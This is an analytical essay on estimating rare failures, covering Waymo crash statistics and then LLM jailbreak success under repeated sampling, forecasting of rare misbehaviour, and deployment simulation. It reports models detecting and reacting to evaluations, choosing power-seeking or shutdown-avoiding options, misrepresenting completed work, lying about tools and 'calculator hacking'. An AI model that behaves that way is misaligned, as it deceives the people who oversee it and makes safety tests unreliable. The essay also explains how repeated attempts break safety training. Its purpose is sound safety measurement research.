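The injury data suggest that Waymo's crashes have a lighter tail of harm than human drivers' crashes. A low crash rate alone would not show this, because the remaining crashes could be more often disastrous. Serious crashes make up 1.6% of Waymo's injury crashes (3 of 183) and 5.7% of the human benchmark's. If Waymo's injury crashes had been as severe as the human ones, about 10 would have been serious, and the chance of three or fewer would have been below 1%.

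Part of this difference could come from reporting, since Waymo has to report minor injuries that a human driver might not. Comparing only crashes in which an airbag deployed avoids most of this problem. Serious crashes make up 3.8% of these crashes for Waymo and 13% for human drivers. If Waymo's true share were the same as that of human drivers, the chance of seeing so few serious crashes would again be below 1%.

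The pattern may reverse among the worst crashes. The city rates imply one serious crash in Phoenix and two in San Francisco, so both fatal crashes could be among the three. The national death rate is only about a twentieth of Waymo's human benchmark for serious crashes. Even if a tenth of serious human crashes were fatal, the chance of two or more fatal crashes out of three would be less than 3%. Three crashes are very weak evidence, but there is a plausible explanation. A car that avoids most preventable crashes is left mainly with unpreventable ones, which may often involve someone else driving very fast. The remaining crashes could then be deadlier on average even as deaths per mile fell.

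None of these comparisons gives a value for the harm tail index b, because estimating b requires a severity measurement for each crash. Waymo estimates one measure of severity, the change in velocity during the collision, and reports that it was below 1 mile per hour in 41% of crashes. Researchers could fit the whole distribution of these velocity changes, but human drivers' minor collisions are too poorly recorded for a full comparison with Waymo's.

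### Failures that miles do not average out

In December 2025, a large power cut in San Francisco left Waymo cars stranded at intersections, where they blocked traffic. The company suspended its service until the power returned. Officials worried that the cars would block emergency crews and people trying to flee if the same thing happened in a disaster.

Confidence intervals that assume independent failures are too narrow when the failures share a cause. Suppose a power cut stalls 500 cars. If we treat the stalls as 500 independent failures, the 95% interval for that amount of driving is 457 to 546 stalls. But the power cut was a single event, and the 95% interval for a single event is 0.025 to 5.6 events. At 500 cars per event, that is 13 to 2,800 stalls.

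More miles on ordinary days would not narrow this range, because each power cut counts as only one trial. To show with 95% confidence that the fleet stalls in fewer than one in ten large power cuts, Waymo would need 29 of them without a stall. The harm can also grow faster than the number of stopped cars. A fire engine can usually get round one stationary car, but it may not get through a district where every junction has one. Crash statistics also leave out cars that stop without hitting anything.

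Floods are another shared cause. In 2026 Waymo paused its service in San Antonio after floodwater swept a car away, and later in Atlanta, Dallas, Houston, Austin and Nashville. It recalled its robotaxis over the problem. In November it stopped service in San Francisco during heavy rain, after its cars had halted on flooded streets. An operator can prevent repeated accidents by withdrawing a whole fleet at once, which nobody can do with human drivers. But the cars also share software, so one mistake can affect all of them.

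The school-bus failures had a different pattern, with one error recurring over many months. Drivers must stop when a school bus extends its stop arms, because children may be crossing. Austin's school district reported that Waymo cars illegally passed its buses 20 times between the start of the school year and 1 December 2025. Waymo finished installing a software fix on 17 November and issued a recall on 8 December. By 15 January the district had reported four more violations. Schools were closed for part of that time, so the weekly rate had not clearly fallen.

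One of the four, on 12 January, was the remote assistant's mistake. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, found that six vehicles passed that bus, including one just ahead of the Waymo and one just behind it. Human drivers clearly make this mistake too, but comparing them with Waymo's cars would require knowing how often each group meets a stopped bus.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. The agency said most of the incidents in its earlier investigation had occurred after the fix was complete. Repairs that fail in this way violate the assumption behind the k/t decline.

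Averaging over miles also makes the error look rarer than it is. Waymo had driven 10.7 million miles in Austin by the end of 2025, so the 20 violations work out to about one per 536,000 miles, but most of those miles involved no school bus. Neither Waymo nor the school district has published how many stopped school buses the cars met. If they met 2,000, they passed 1 in 100 illegally, and if they met 200, 1 in 10.

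## Jailbreaks: how success grows with repeated attempts

Few people in the taxi data were trying to make the cars fail, but someone attacking a chatbot chooses the question and can ask it thousands of times. A jailbreak succeeds when a model gives help that its safety training should have made it refuse. Each attempt, or trial, is one response to one harmful request. Repetition helps because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a request 99 times and comply on the hundredth.

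Researchers usually report the *attack success rate*, the fraction of harmful requests in a test set that an attack breaks. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is a fraction of requests, not of responses. A request commonly counts as broken if the attack succeeds in any one of the responses to it. If every attempt has a 1% chance of success, the same attack has a success rate of 1% after one attempt, about 60% after 90 and about 98% after 400, so the rate means little without the number of attempts.

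### A power law made of exponentials

In 2024, Hughes and colleagues found that success over a set of harmful requests follows a power law in the number of attempts, according to Schaeffer and colleagues. If N is the number of attempts per request, their formula is

−ln(success rate) ≈ c · N^−s,

where c and s depend on the model and the type of attack. When the attack has broken nearly every request, the left side almost equals the unbroken share. At 99% success, for example, it is 0.01005 and the unbroken share is 0.01. At 10% success it is 2.3 and the unbroken share is 0.9, so s is the survival exponent only once most requests have broken.

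The power law appears only in the average over requests, as an exact case shows. Suppose the success rates q of the requests are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The share still unbroken after N attempts is

∫₀¹ (1−q)^N dq = 1/(N+1).

After 9 attempts each, 10% of requests have still not succeeded, and after 99 attempts, 1% have not. If every request had the average success rate of 50% per attempt, fewer than 0.1% would remain unsuccessful after ten attempts.

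Among requests that have survived N attempts, the next attempt breaks a fraction 1/(N+2). The first attempt therefore breaks half of all requests, but after 98 failures the next breaks only 1% of those left. For a general survival exponent s, the fraction is about s/N, which has the same form as the k/t law for software under test. The fraction falls here because the attack has already broken the easy requests, whereas in software testing the failure rate falls because engineers repair the common faults.

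Schaeffer and colleagues checked the explanation against the 2024 data, which covered versions of Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 8B tested on 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. For each request, the negative logarithm of the success rate fell exponentially as attempts increased, as expected if attempts are independent. For all the models except Llama 3 8B, the distribution of success rates across requests had roughly the power-law shape near zero that the explanation requires. A good fit also needed an adjustable upper limit, because the highest success rate for most models was nearer 1% or 10% than 100%.

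For Llama 3 8B, the share of requests that attackers had not yet broken fell faster than a power law would. Attackers could break all 159 requests within the allowed number of attempts, so no group of nearly unbreakable requests slowed the decline.

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest two reasons why such power laws appear. People who build test sets deliberately include a range of difficulties, and researchers are more likely to pursue a striking pattern than a dull one. If the first reason is right, s depends on the choice of requests as much as on the model. A developer could then change s by adding or removing hard requests, without changing the model.

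### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

Developers want to know how a model will withstand thousands of jailbreak attempts without paying to run that many. Measuring each request's success rate in a small test and using it to calculate the chance of a jailbreak in a larger one understates the risk. A request with a success rate of one in a thousand has a 90% chance of failing on all of its first hundred attempts. Its measured rate would then be zero, and so would its predicted chance of ever succeeding, even though it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a thousand attempts.

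Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, instead assume that success rates across requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two adjustable numbers, one of which is the survival exponent s. They estimate s from the small test, then multiply the share of requests still unbroken after n attempts by (n/N)^s to predict the share after N. When both adjustable numbers are 1, the distribution is flat and the share unbroken after N attempts is exactly 1/(N+1).

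They tested this with three attacks, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B) and two automated judges, again on 159 HarmBench requests. They made 10,000 attempts on each request to establish the true curve, then drew 100 of them as the small test. Their prediction of the success rate at 1,000 attempts was off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. In the worst of the twelve combinations, the true rate was 88.6%, their prediction was 82.5% and the obvious method gave 67.0%.

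The table shows what the exponent means for the three attacks on GPT-4.1-mini under one of the judges. The first-attempt rates and the last column are calculated from the fitted values.

| Attack | Success on first attempt | Fitted s | Success after 1,000 attempts | Extra attempts needed to halve the unbroken share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 27% | 0.16 | 75.2% | 76 times as many |
| B | 15% | 0.37 | 92.6% | 6.5 times as many |
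| C | 20% | 0.99 | 99.97% | twice as many |

Attack A is the most successful of the three on a single attempt but the least successful after a thousand. Attack B overtakes it by the fifteenth attempt. Feng and colleagues write at one point that a small exponent means risk grows quickly with the number of attempts, but their formula implies that it grows slowly.

The Beta distribution passed a goodness-of-fit test for nine of the twelve combinations, was marginal for one and failed for two. With only 159 requests, a pass is weak evidence. The accurate predictions are stronger evidence, but they extend the data only tenfold. Over a range that short, a power law and a slowly bending curve can give nearly the same predictions.

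The method also suggests how to divide a testing budget. In a simulation with 10,000 total attempts and a true s of 0.4, Feng and colleagues estimated s most precisely by trying about 1,000 requests ten times each. Cutting the number of requests in the real data from 159 to 40 raised the average error from 1.7 to 2.9 points. But ten attempts can hardly distinguish a request that succeeds once in a thousand attempts from one that succeeds once in a million. The advice to spread attempts across many requests therefore depends on the Beta distribution holding in the tail, where such a test collects almost no data.

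### The dispute over the tail

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found that strong attacks can produce a faster decline than any power law. In their formula, the unbroken share after many attempts is about

C · N^−s · e^(−μN),

where e^−μ is the highest probability of a safe response that any request can approach. If some requests are almost perfectly safe, μ is zero and the power law remains. If a strong attack leaves even the safest requests with some chance of breaking, μ is positive and the exponential factor eventually dominates. Suppose the safest request breaks once in a thousand attempts. The exponential factor is 0.90 after 100 attempts, when it would be easy to overlook, 0.37 after 1,000 and 0.00005 after 10,000.

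In experiments by Halder and colleagues, the power law held when there was no attack or a weak one. Under attack, the curve for the small model Llama-3.2-3B bent well away from a straight line on logarithmic axes, while the curve for GPT-Turbo-4.5, a stronger model, stayed nearly straight. The researchers conclude that the curve's shape depends on how strong the attack is relative to the model's safety training.

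Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes both the power law and the cause of the exponential decline. He argues that success rates across requests are close to log-normal. After N attempts, the requests that have not yet succeeded are mostly those with success rates around 1/N or lower. Under a log-normal, requests become scarcer at an accelerating pace as their success rate falls. The local exponent (the slope of the survival curve at a given N on logarithmic axes) therefore rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of N. It rises more slowly when the success rates are more widely spread.

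Biroli's main tests used two versions of the open model Qwen2.5, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and 400 requests from another standard set, AdvBench. He fitted his model to a test with 100 variations of each request, then predicted the unbroken share in a separate test with up to 10,000. His predictions were typically wrong by a factor of 1.2 on both models (an error of 0.09 in the base-10 logarithm of the share). Predictions from the Beta distribution were typically wrong by a factor of 1.7 on the 3-billion-parameter model (0.22) and 1.9 on the 7-billion-parameter one (0.29).

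The result for the smaller model is weaker than it looks. The two methods were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts and differed only after the share of unbroken requests had fallen below one in a thousand, which is less than half a request out of 400. On the 7-billion-parameter model, they differed within a few hundred attempts, when many requests were still unbroken.

The fit behind his forecasts used 300 responses to each of the 100 variations, or 30,000 per request, three times as many as the test it predicted. The result supports the log-normal shape, but it does not show that a small test is enough to forecast a large one.

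Biroli reports that the local exponent on the 3-billion model rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 between 100 and 1,000 attempts. The upper part of that range is hard to interpret because by then a handful of requests made up most of the unbroken share. The 7-billion model's results are easier to interpret because no single request accounted for more than half of the unbroken share until 5,000 attempts. The table gives the 7-billion model's local exponents under two automated judges, Granite Guardian and HarmBench's classifier.

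| Attempts | Granite | HarmBench classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| 300 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| 3,000 | 0.89 | 0.65 |

Both columns rise without levelling off, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed exponent. If the exponent stayed at 0.24 from 100 attempts onwards, the share of requests still unbroken would fall by a factor of 2.3 by 3,000 attempts, but the exponents in the right-hand column imply a factor of about 4.6. A developer who fits a power law to a small test will therefore overestimate how many requests hold out against a persistent attacker.

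### Whether the exponential decline is real

If every request in a finite set has some chance of breaking, the share still unbroken must eventually fall exponentially. Once the others have broken, only the hardest request remains, and its chance of surviving falls exponentially with the number of attempts. Biroli attributes the crossover to this effect. On the 3-billion model, the curve left his predicted path after roughly a hundred attempts, about when the hardest of the 400 requests had probably broken. When he repeated the calculation on random subsets of the requests, larger subsets followed the predicted path for longer. If every possible request had a common minimum chance of breaking, adding requests should eventually stop delaying the crossover.

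This is good evidence about his own data, but it does not refute Halder and colleagues. They observed a change of shape when the attack became stronger, and both accounts predict one. A stronger attack may give all requests a minimum success rate, or it may make the hardest request in the test set easier, so the finite set runs out sooner. To separate the two, someone would have to repeat their strong attacks on, say, 400 requests and then 4,000 of the same kind, and see whether the crossover moves. Schaeffer and colleagues' exception, Llama 3 8B, could be another case of a test set running out, since attackers had broken all 159 requests.

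The log-normal has passed several checks. Biroli fitted it to half of the requests and predicted the other half, with errors of 0.02 to 0.07 under his stricter labels, compared with 0.11 to 0.21 for the Beta distribution. On 200 HarmBench requests, the errors under Granite were 0.11 and 0.19. He did not compare it with a Beta distribution with an adjustable upper limit, which Schaeffer and colleagues had found essential to a good fit, so some of the log-normal's advantage may disappear in that comparison.

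He tested five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and only the two Qwen models had enough data for the long forecasts. Most attempts used a method that requires access to a model's internals, which users of a commercial chatbot do not have. He also tuned the strength of the attack so that typical success rates per attempt were between 1% and 5%. On larger models with more layers of protection, success rates could be distributed differently, and a few requests might almost never succeed.

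### How judges' mistakes bend the curve

Somebody has to decide whether each response is harmful, and with millions of responses that is usually another language model or a simple program. Even a small rate of false alarms becomes serious when a request has many chances to trigger one. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 attempts is

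1 − 0.99^50 = 39.5%.

Nguyen and colleagues use this example to show that a judge can look accurate on single responses yet mark two-fifths of unbroken requests as broken.

False alarms also change the shape of the curve. A request still counts as unbroken after an attempt only if the attempt fails and the judge doesn't mistake that failure for a success. With a per-attempt success rate of q and a false-alarm rate of ε, this happens with probability (1−ε)(1−q), so the measured unbroken share after N attempts is the true share multiplied by (1−ε)^N. The table shows the effect of a 1% false-alarm rate when success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

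| Attempts | Truly unbroken | Apparently unbroken |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 8.2% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| 100 | 0.99% | 0.36% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.000004% |

A perfect power law combined with an imperfect judge thus produces the kind of formula that Halder and colleagues proposed, with μ close to ε. A crossover could come from the attack, the finite test set or the judge.

Biroli's results depended on which judge was used. He labelled 500 of the 3-billion model's responses by hand, without seeing the judges' verdicts. After weighting the sample to match the full test, he found that only 14% of the responses flagged by Granite were harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by the HarmBench classifier. Among the 20 hardest requests, he agreed with only 2 of 97 flags raised by Granite alone. Granite flagged about 1.4% of the responses to those requests, nearly all of them wrongly, which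 is why even the hardest request appeared to break after about a hundred attempts. Under the HarmBench classifier, Biroli expects that point to come only at around 20,000 attempts.

Granite may also have made the success rates look more alike than they are. Success rates for the middle 95% of requests to the 3-billion-parameter model vary by a factor of about 9 under Granite's labels, but about 90 under the HarmBench classifier's. A narrower spread makes the local exponent rise faster, so false alarms probably account for part of the gap between the values of 0.1 and 2. The log-normal still fits better than the Beta distribution with the HarmBench labels. Its error was 0.02 versus 0.19 on the 3-billion-parameter model, and 0.03 versus 0.24 on the 7-billion-parameter one.

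Judges miss harmful responses too. In Biroli's sample, 3 of the 96 responses that both judges had passed were harmful. Both judges passed 3.8 million responses, so at that rate they would have missed about 119,000 harmful ones. With only three cases, the true number could be between about 40,000 and 340,000, but even the low end exceeds the roughly 29,000 harmful responses that at least one judge caught.

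Missed successes distort the curve's shape less. If a judge catches one in five successes on every request, each measured success rate is a fifth of the true one. The curve then shifts sideways on logarithmic axes but keeps its slope, so s is unchanged. However, attackers need only a fifth as many attempts as the test suggests. A judge that misses successes mainly on certain requests would also distort the slope.

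Nguyen and colleagues measured how much results can differ between judges. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B without any attack, 100 times each, at a standard randomness setting. A program that looks only for refusal phrases counted 100% of the requests as broken, a trained classifier counted 80%, and the language model Qwen3, following written criteria, counted 50%. An informal reading by hand gave about 42%. Some responses without a refusal were incoherent text that contained words from the request.

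Still, with one response per request, none of the 50 requests counted as broken under any of the three judges. By the zero-failure rule, 50 responses without a success show only that the average success rate per attempt is below about 6%. At such rates, many requests could break within 100 attempts, so a test with one response per request can make a model look far safer than it is under repeated attempts.

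### Attempts that build on one another

The curves so far describe independent attempts at a fixed success rate. A person or program that revises its approach after each refusal can raise that rate. Such an attacker may succeed much sooner than the curve predicts, or may spend hours on variations of an idea that will never work. Biroli's model excludes these adaptive attacks.

For such attacks, the number of responses is a poor measure of effort. In one comparison, Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that ran five separate searches, with up to 25 responses in all, against a rival that got a single response. The first attack succeeded on 64% of requests and the rival on 32%. When they cut the first attack to one search of up to five responses and gave the rival five responses, the first succeeded on 16% and the rival on 66%. Because the numbers of searches and responses both changed, we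 can't tell from this experiment which mattered more.

Computing power is a broader measure of effort, because it includes the work of devising each attempt. Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran used it to compare four kinds of attack, and fitted a saturating exponential, a curve that rises quickly and then levels off. Their curve tracks a success score against computing power, so it doesn't directly contradict a power law for the number of unbroken requests. But if success levels off below 100%, some requests stay safe from that method however much computing power the attacker uses, whereas under a power law the unbroken share keeps shrinking towards zero.

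The averaging explanation assumes that each request is broken independently, but an attacker may find a general jailbreak that works on many requests at once, much as one power cut stalled many of Waymo's cars. A test of 400 requests then provides fewer than 400 independent pieces of evidence about how long the model's defences will last. If one method breaks all 400, the test has recorded a single discovery, and the number of attempts it took gives only a rough idea of how many the next attacker will need.

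## Language models in use: forecasting rare misbehaviour from small tests

The jailbreak experiments tried a few hundred requests up to thousands of times each. Once a company releases a model, it also receives many more different queries. A safety test usually contains hundreds or thousands of queries, while the public sends language models billions a day. If one query in ten million makes a model misbehave, a test of 10,000 queries has a 0.1% chance of including such a query, but a billion queries will include about a hundred.

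In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast failures at a larger scale from a test in which none occur. They start from the *elicitation probability*, the probability that a single sampled response to a query shows a given behaviour. A query that produces the behaviour once in a thousand samples and one that produces it once in a billion will both probably get a harmless answer in a test, but their elicitation probabilities differ a millionfold. Measuring these probabilities shows how close the model came to failing.

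Jones and colleagues forecast three kinds of risk:

- *Worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among n queries.
- *Behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%.
- *Aggregate risk* is the chance that at least one of n queries produces the behaviour when the model answers each query once. It equals 1 − (1−p₁)(1−p₂)…(1−pₙ), where the p's are the elicitation probabilities.

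The three risk measures can differ greatly. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 50,000 chance of eliciting the misbehaviour, the worst-query risk is 0.002% and no query comes near a 50% threshold, but the aggregate risk, the chance that at least one query elicits it, is 86%.

### A line through the ten riskiest queries

All three risks depend on queries with unusually high elicitation probabilities, which a small test may not contain. The method extrapolates to them in four steps:

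1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test query and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p). A higher p gives a higher score.
2. Take the ten highest scores and pair each with the share of test queries that score at least as high. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest score goes with 1 in 1,000 and the tenth highest with 1 in 100.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of that share against the score.
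4. Extend the line to a share of 1 in n and convert the score there back into a probability, Q(n). This is the forecast worst-query risk for n queries.

Suppose the line fitted to a test of 1,000 queries gives an elicitation probability of 1 in 100 million at a share of 1 in 100, and 1 in a million at a share of 1 in 1,000. The corresponding scores are −2.91 and −2.63, so each tenfold increase in queries adds 0.29 to the score. The table extends the line.

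| Number of queries, n | −log₁₀ Q(n) | Worst-query risk, Q(n) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 6 | 1 in a million |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 4.5 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.4 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 2.5 | 1 in 340 |

The middle column, −log Q(n), follows a power law. It shrinks by a quarter with every tenfold increase in n, so it falls as n^−0.125. The elicitation probability itself does not follow a power law, since it rises 32-fold in the first forecast step, 13-fold in the second and 7-fold in the third. The exponent is also not a direct measure of the rate exponent a, because thousands of differently worded queries may trigger the same failure mode.

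The forecasts are sensitive to the slope of the line. If the line had passed through 1 in 320,000 instead of 1 in a million at 1,000 queries, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 1 in 400 instead of 1 in 2,400. The line is fitted to only ten points, so chance differences between test sets can easily move it that much.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which deals with the largest values in big samples. For a wide range of distributions, the distribution of the largest value approaches one of three standard shapes as the sample grows. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution, which makes the line straight far out in the tail. They justify this by analogy with how a model's prediction error falls during training, so the evidence has to come from how accurate the forecasts are.

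A line that never levels off also implies that Q(n) approaches 1, meaning that with enough queries, one will produce the behaviour almost every time. Schaeffer and colleagues' jailbreak data suggest this is not always true, since most models' success rates levelled off well below 100%. Long-range forecasts for such models would be too high.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues wrote 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances and had a model generate 100,000 queries for each. They then measured the probability that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both would answer with one particular harmful sentence. They could calculate this probability without sampling, which made it practical to check the forecasts against tens of thousands of queries.

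Of the forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, with tests of 100 to 1,000 queries and deployments of 10,000 to 90,000, 72% were that close. The table compares the average errors with those of a log-normal fit. An error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Log-normal fit |
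|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 (a factor of 50) | 2.4 (a factor of 250) |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 (a factor of 6) | 3.7 (a factor of 4,500) |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 (a factor of 19) | 2.5 (a factor of 330) |

Of the forecasts, 72% were within a factor of ten, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. The method therefore usually works but sometimes fails badly. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even these failures were small in absolute terms, and the average absolute error was below 0.02.

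For safety, an underestimate is worse than an overestimate. The line underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, and the log-normal did so 72% of the time. An unbiased method would underestimate it half the time, so the line tends to overestimate the risk.

This comparison is weak evidence about the shape of the tail. Jones and colleagues fitted the log-normal curve to every test query instead of the top ten, so its errors may come mostly from the many ordinary queries that determine the fit. The curve also describes −log p, whereas in Biroli's jailbreak work the success rates themselves are log-normal. With tests of only 100 queries, the two methods were about equally accurate at forecasting the worst of 10,000 (errors of 2.15 and 2.10). The results mainly show that, in a large enough test, the riskiest queries predict the tail better than the average ones do.

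In a smaller experiment that came closer to real misuse, Jones and colleagues sent 10,000 queries to Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampled each at least 100 times, and counted responses that contained a key term from the harmful answer. The average forecasting error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. In three-quarters of cases, they correctly forecast whether the worst query would produce such a response more than 50% of the time.

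They also tested for misaligned actions in ordinary work. They generated 100,000 system prompts, the instructions a company gives a model before users arrive, for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were wrong by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal forecasts. Developers most need a forecast for questions where no prompt in the test pushed that probability above 50%. On those questions, both errors were larger and the gap between them smaller, at 0.14 and 0.18. A model's choice between two written options may also differ from what it does when it can act freely.

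None of the experiments extrapolated by more than a factor of a thousand. Forecasting from 1,000 test queries to a billion would require a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues expect this to work because the line on logarithmic axes only has to be somewhat longer. But when they used the method to choose between two models for generating attacks, it tended to overestimate, more so for longer forecasts.

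### Sampling from an unsafe copy of the model

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence, but a model can give the same harmful help in many different wordings. To cover these, a tester has to sample responses and have a judge read them. If a query produces a harmful response once in 10,000 samples, the tester needs about 100,000 samples to see ten.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduced this cost with *importance sampling*. They sample from a version of the model that misbehaves often, then correct for how much less often the real model would write the same responses. To make the unsafe version, they add a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal activity, which makes it less likely to refuse. For k responses from the unsafe version, the estimated failure rate of the real model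 is

(1/k) · Σ h(xᵢ) · P(xᵢ)/U(xᵢ),

where h is 1 if response xᵢ is harmful and 0 if it is not, and P and U are the probabilities that the real model and the unsafe version would write exactly that response.

Suppose 250 of 500 responses from the unsafe version are harmful, and P/U averages 1/5,000 for those 250. The estimate is then 250/500 × 1/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. If the tester had instead sampled 500 responses from the real model, there would have been a 95% chance of seeing no harmful ones.

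The unsafe version must resemble the real model. If it writes harmful answers in a style the real model would almost never use, nearly all the ratios are close to zero, so the estimate depends on a few responses. Angell and colleagues therefore blend the two models' word choices and can let the unsafe version write only the opening of a response before the real model takes over. They choose these settings using a tenth of the queries.

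Researchers tested five open models on 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard test set. Their estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 direct samples per request, but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for flattery and made-up facts in response to harmless questions, and it saved the most samples where the behaviour was rarest.

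Direct sampling gave only imprecise rates to compare with the method's estimates. Ten harmful responses in 10,000 give a 95% interval from 0.5 to 1.8 per thousand, and one in 10,000 gives an interval from 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. Angell and colleagues also left out requests for which direct sampling found no harmful response. The agreement therefore supports the method down to roughly 1 in 10,000. Some of its estimates, including one of 1 in 200 billion, are far too low to check by direct sampling.

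The direct samples alone show how much a short test can miss. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it produced only its most likely response. When it was sampled 10,000 times per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27%. Some of this increase may come from the automated judge's false alarms, which add up over repeated samples, as they did in the jailbreak tests. Importance sampling used the same judge, so the agreement between the two methods does not rule this out.

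Importance sampling requires access to a model's internals, so developers can use it on their own models before release, but outsiders cannot use it on a commercial chatbot.

### Whether test queries resemble real ones

Even precise elicitation probabilities can be misleading if people phrase their queries differently from the testers. Angell and colleagues used Grok-3 to reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. Rewording often changed the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. Phi-4's probability of helping with one request about spreading xenophobia rose from about 1 in a million with the original wording to 19% with the worst rewording. A typical rewording has a smaller effect, but a person who gets a refusal can keep trying new ones.

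Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the reworded requests to accurately forecast the worst of the other 70%. This was easier than forecasting for new users, because the second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first and the random split probably put rewordings of the same requests in both groups. Jones and colleagues likewise assumed that attackers draw queries from a fixed distribution and do not learn from refusals.

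Models can also recognise tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* on 2 December 2026. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

If a model behaves better when it detects a likely test, the trials in which it does so reveal little about its behaviour in use. If 1,000 runs produce no failure, the zero-failure rule puts the failure rate below 0.3%. But if the model detected a likely test in 960 of those runs, only the other 40 are informative, and they put the rate only below about 7%. More runs of the same kind would lower that limit slowly, since only one in 25 would count.

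A model that suspects it is being tested does not always behave differently, and researchers have barely measured how often it does. OpenAI says that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations. In its own audits, Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity and found that awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. As cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company gave little or no estimate of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, a tester cannot correct a measured failure rate for test awareness.

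### Misbehaviour rates in ChatGPT traffic

One remedy is to test a new model on real past conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They cut off each conversation after a user's message and had the new model write the next response. Another model then graded the response for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, they applied the same grading to real traffic and compared the rates.

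The simulated conversations rarely looked like tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour, it labelled 5.1% of simulated conversations, 5.4% of real ones and at least 98.9% of conventional tests as evaluations.

The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 responses. The researchers finalised these forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the outcomes.

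| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256 | 281 | 259 |
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Sexual content | 89 | 92 | 110 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |
| Claiming to work in the background | 16 | 12 | 8.3 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the true rate. The worst was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The true rate of this behaviour was 21 times the forecast.

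Over three releases, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the measured rates on a logarithmic scale. Some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, so even a crude forecast can have a high correlation. For the 20 GPT-5.4 rates, the simulation's correlation was 0.88, while assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would stay the same gave 0.87. On the score that Williams and colleagues had chosen in advance, the simulation was no better overall than that assumption.

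The simulation is more useful for spotting changes. Among kinds of prohibited content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, it got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, made up of prompts that had caused trouble before, got it right in 7.

Changes in what people ask caused only a small part of the error. Most of the largest errors came from technical differences between the simulation and the real service, such as how tools responded. Without those differences, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) suggests that researchers without access to private traffic use public chat records instead. Even old conversations were fairly informative, with an average error of a factor of 2.4 for a public collection from 2023 and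 2024, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT data. These results are reassuring about ordinary users, but not about attackers or new uses that a more capable model makes possible.

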